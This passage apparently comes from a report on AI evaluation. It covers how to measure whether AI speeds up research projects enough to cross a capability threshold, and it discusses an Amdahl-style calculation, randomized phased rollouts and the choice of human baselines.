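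Even an accurate figure for individual tasks would not show whether AI speeds up whole projects enough to pass the threshold. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it four times as fast, while the other half takes as long as before. The whole project then takes 62.5% of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time, the pace would only double. To pass the threshold, AI would also have to shorten other parts of the project, such as choosing experiments or waiting for them to run.

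Phased rollouts could provide some experimental evidence, and Paskov and colleagues list them among the remedies for problems with controls and contamination. A company could give a new model to a random half of its research teams for two months, leave the others with the previous model, and compare how much useful work each group finished. Teams share code and ideas, so spillover would make the difference look smaller.

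That comparison would also measure only what the new model added over the old one, so several releases could together double the pace without any single trial showing a doubling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds don't say whether the human baseline already includes AI assistance. If a threshold is meant to capture all the acceleration due to AI, the baseline has to exclude AI assistance, even though the company must then rely on an estimate.
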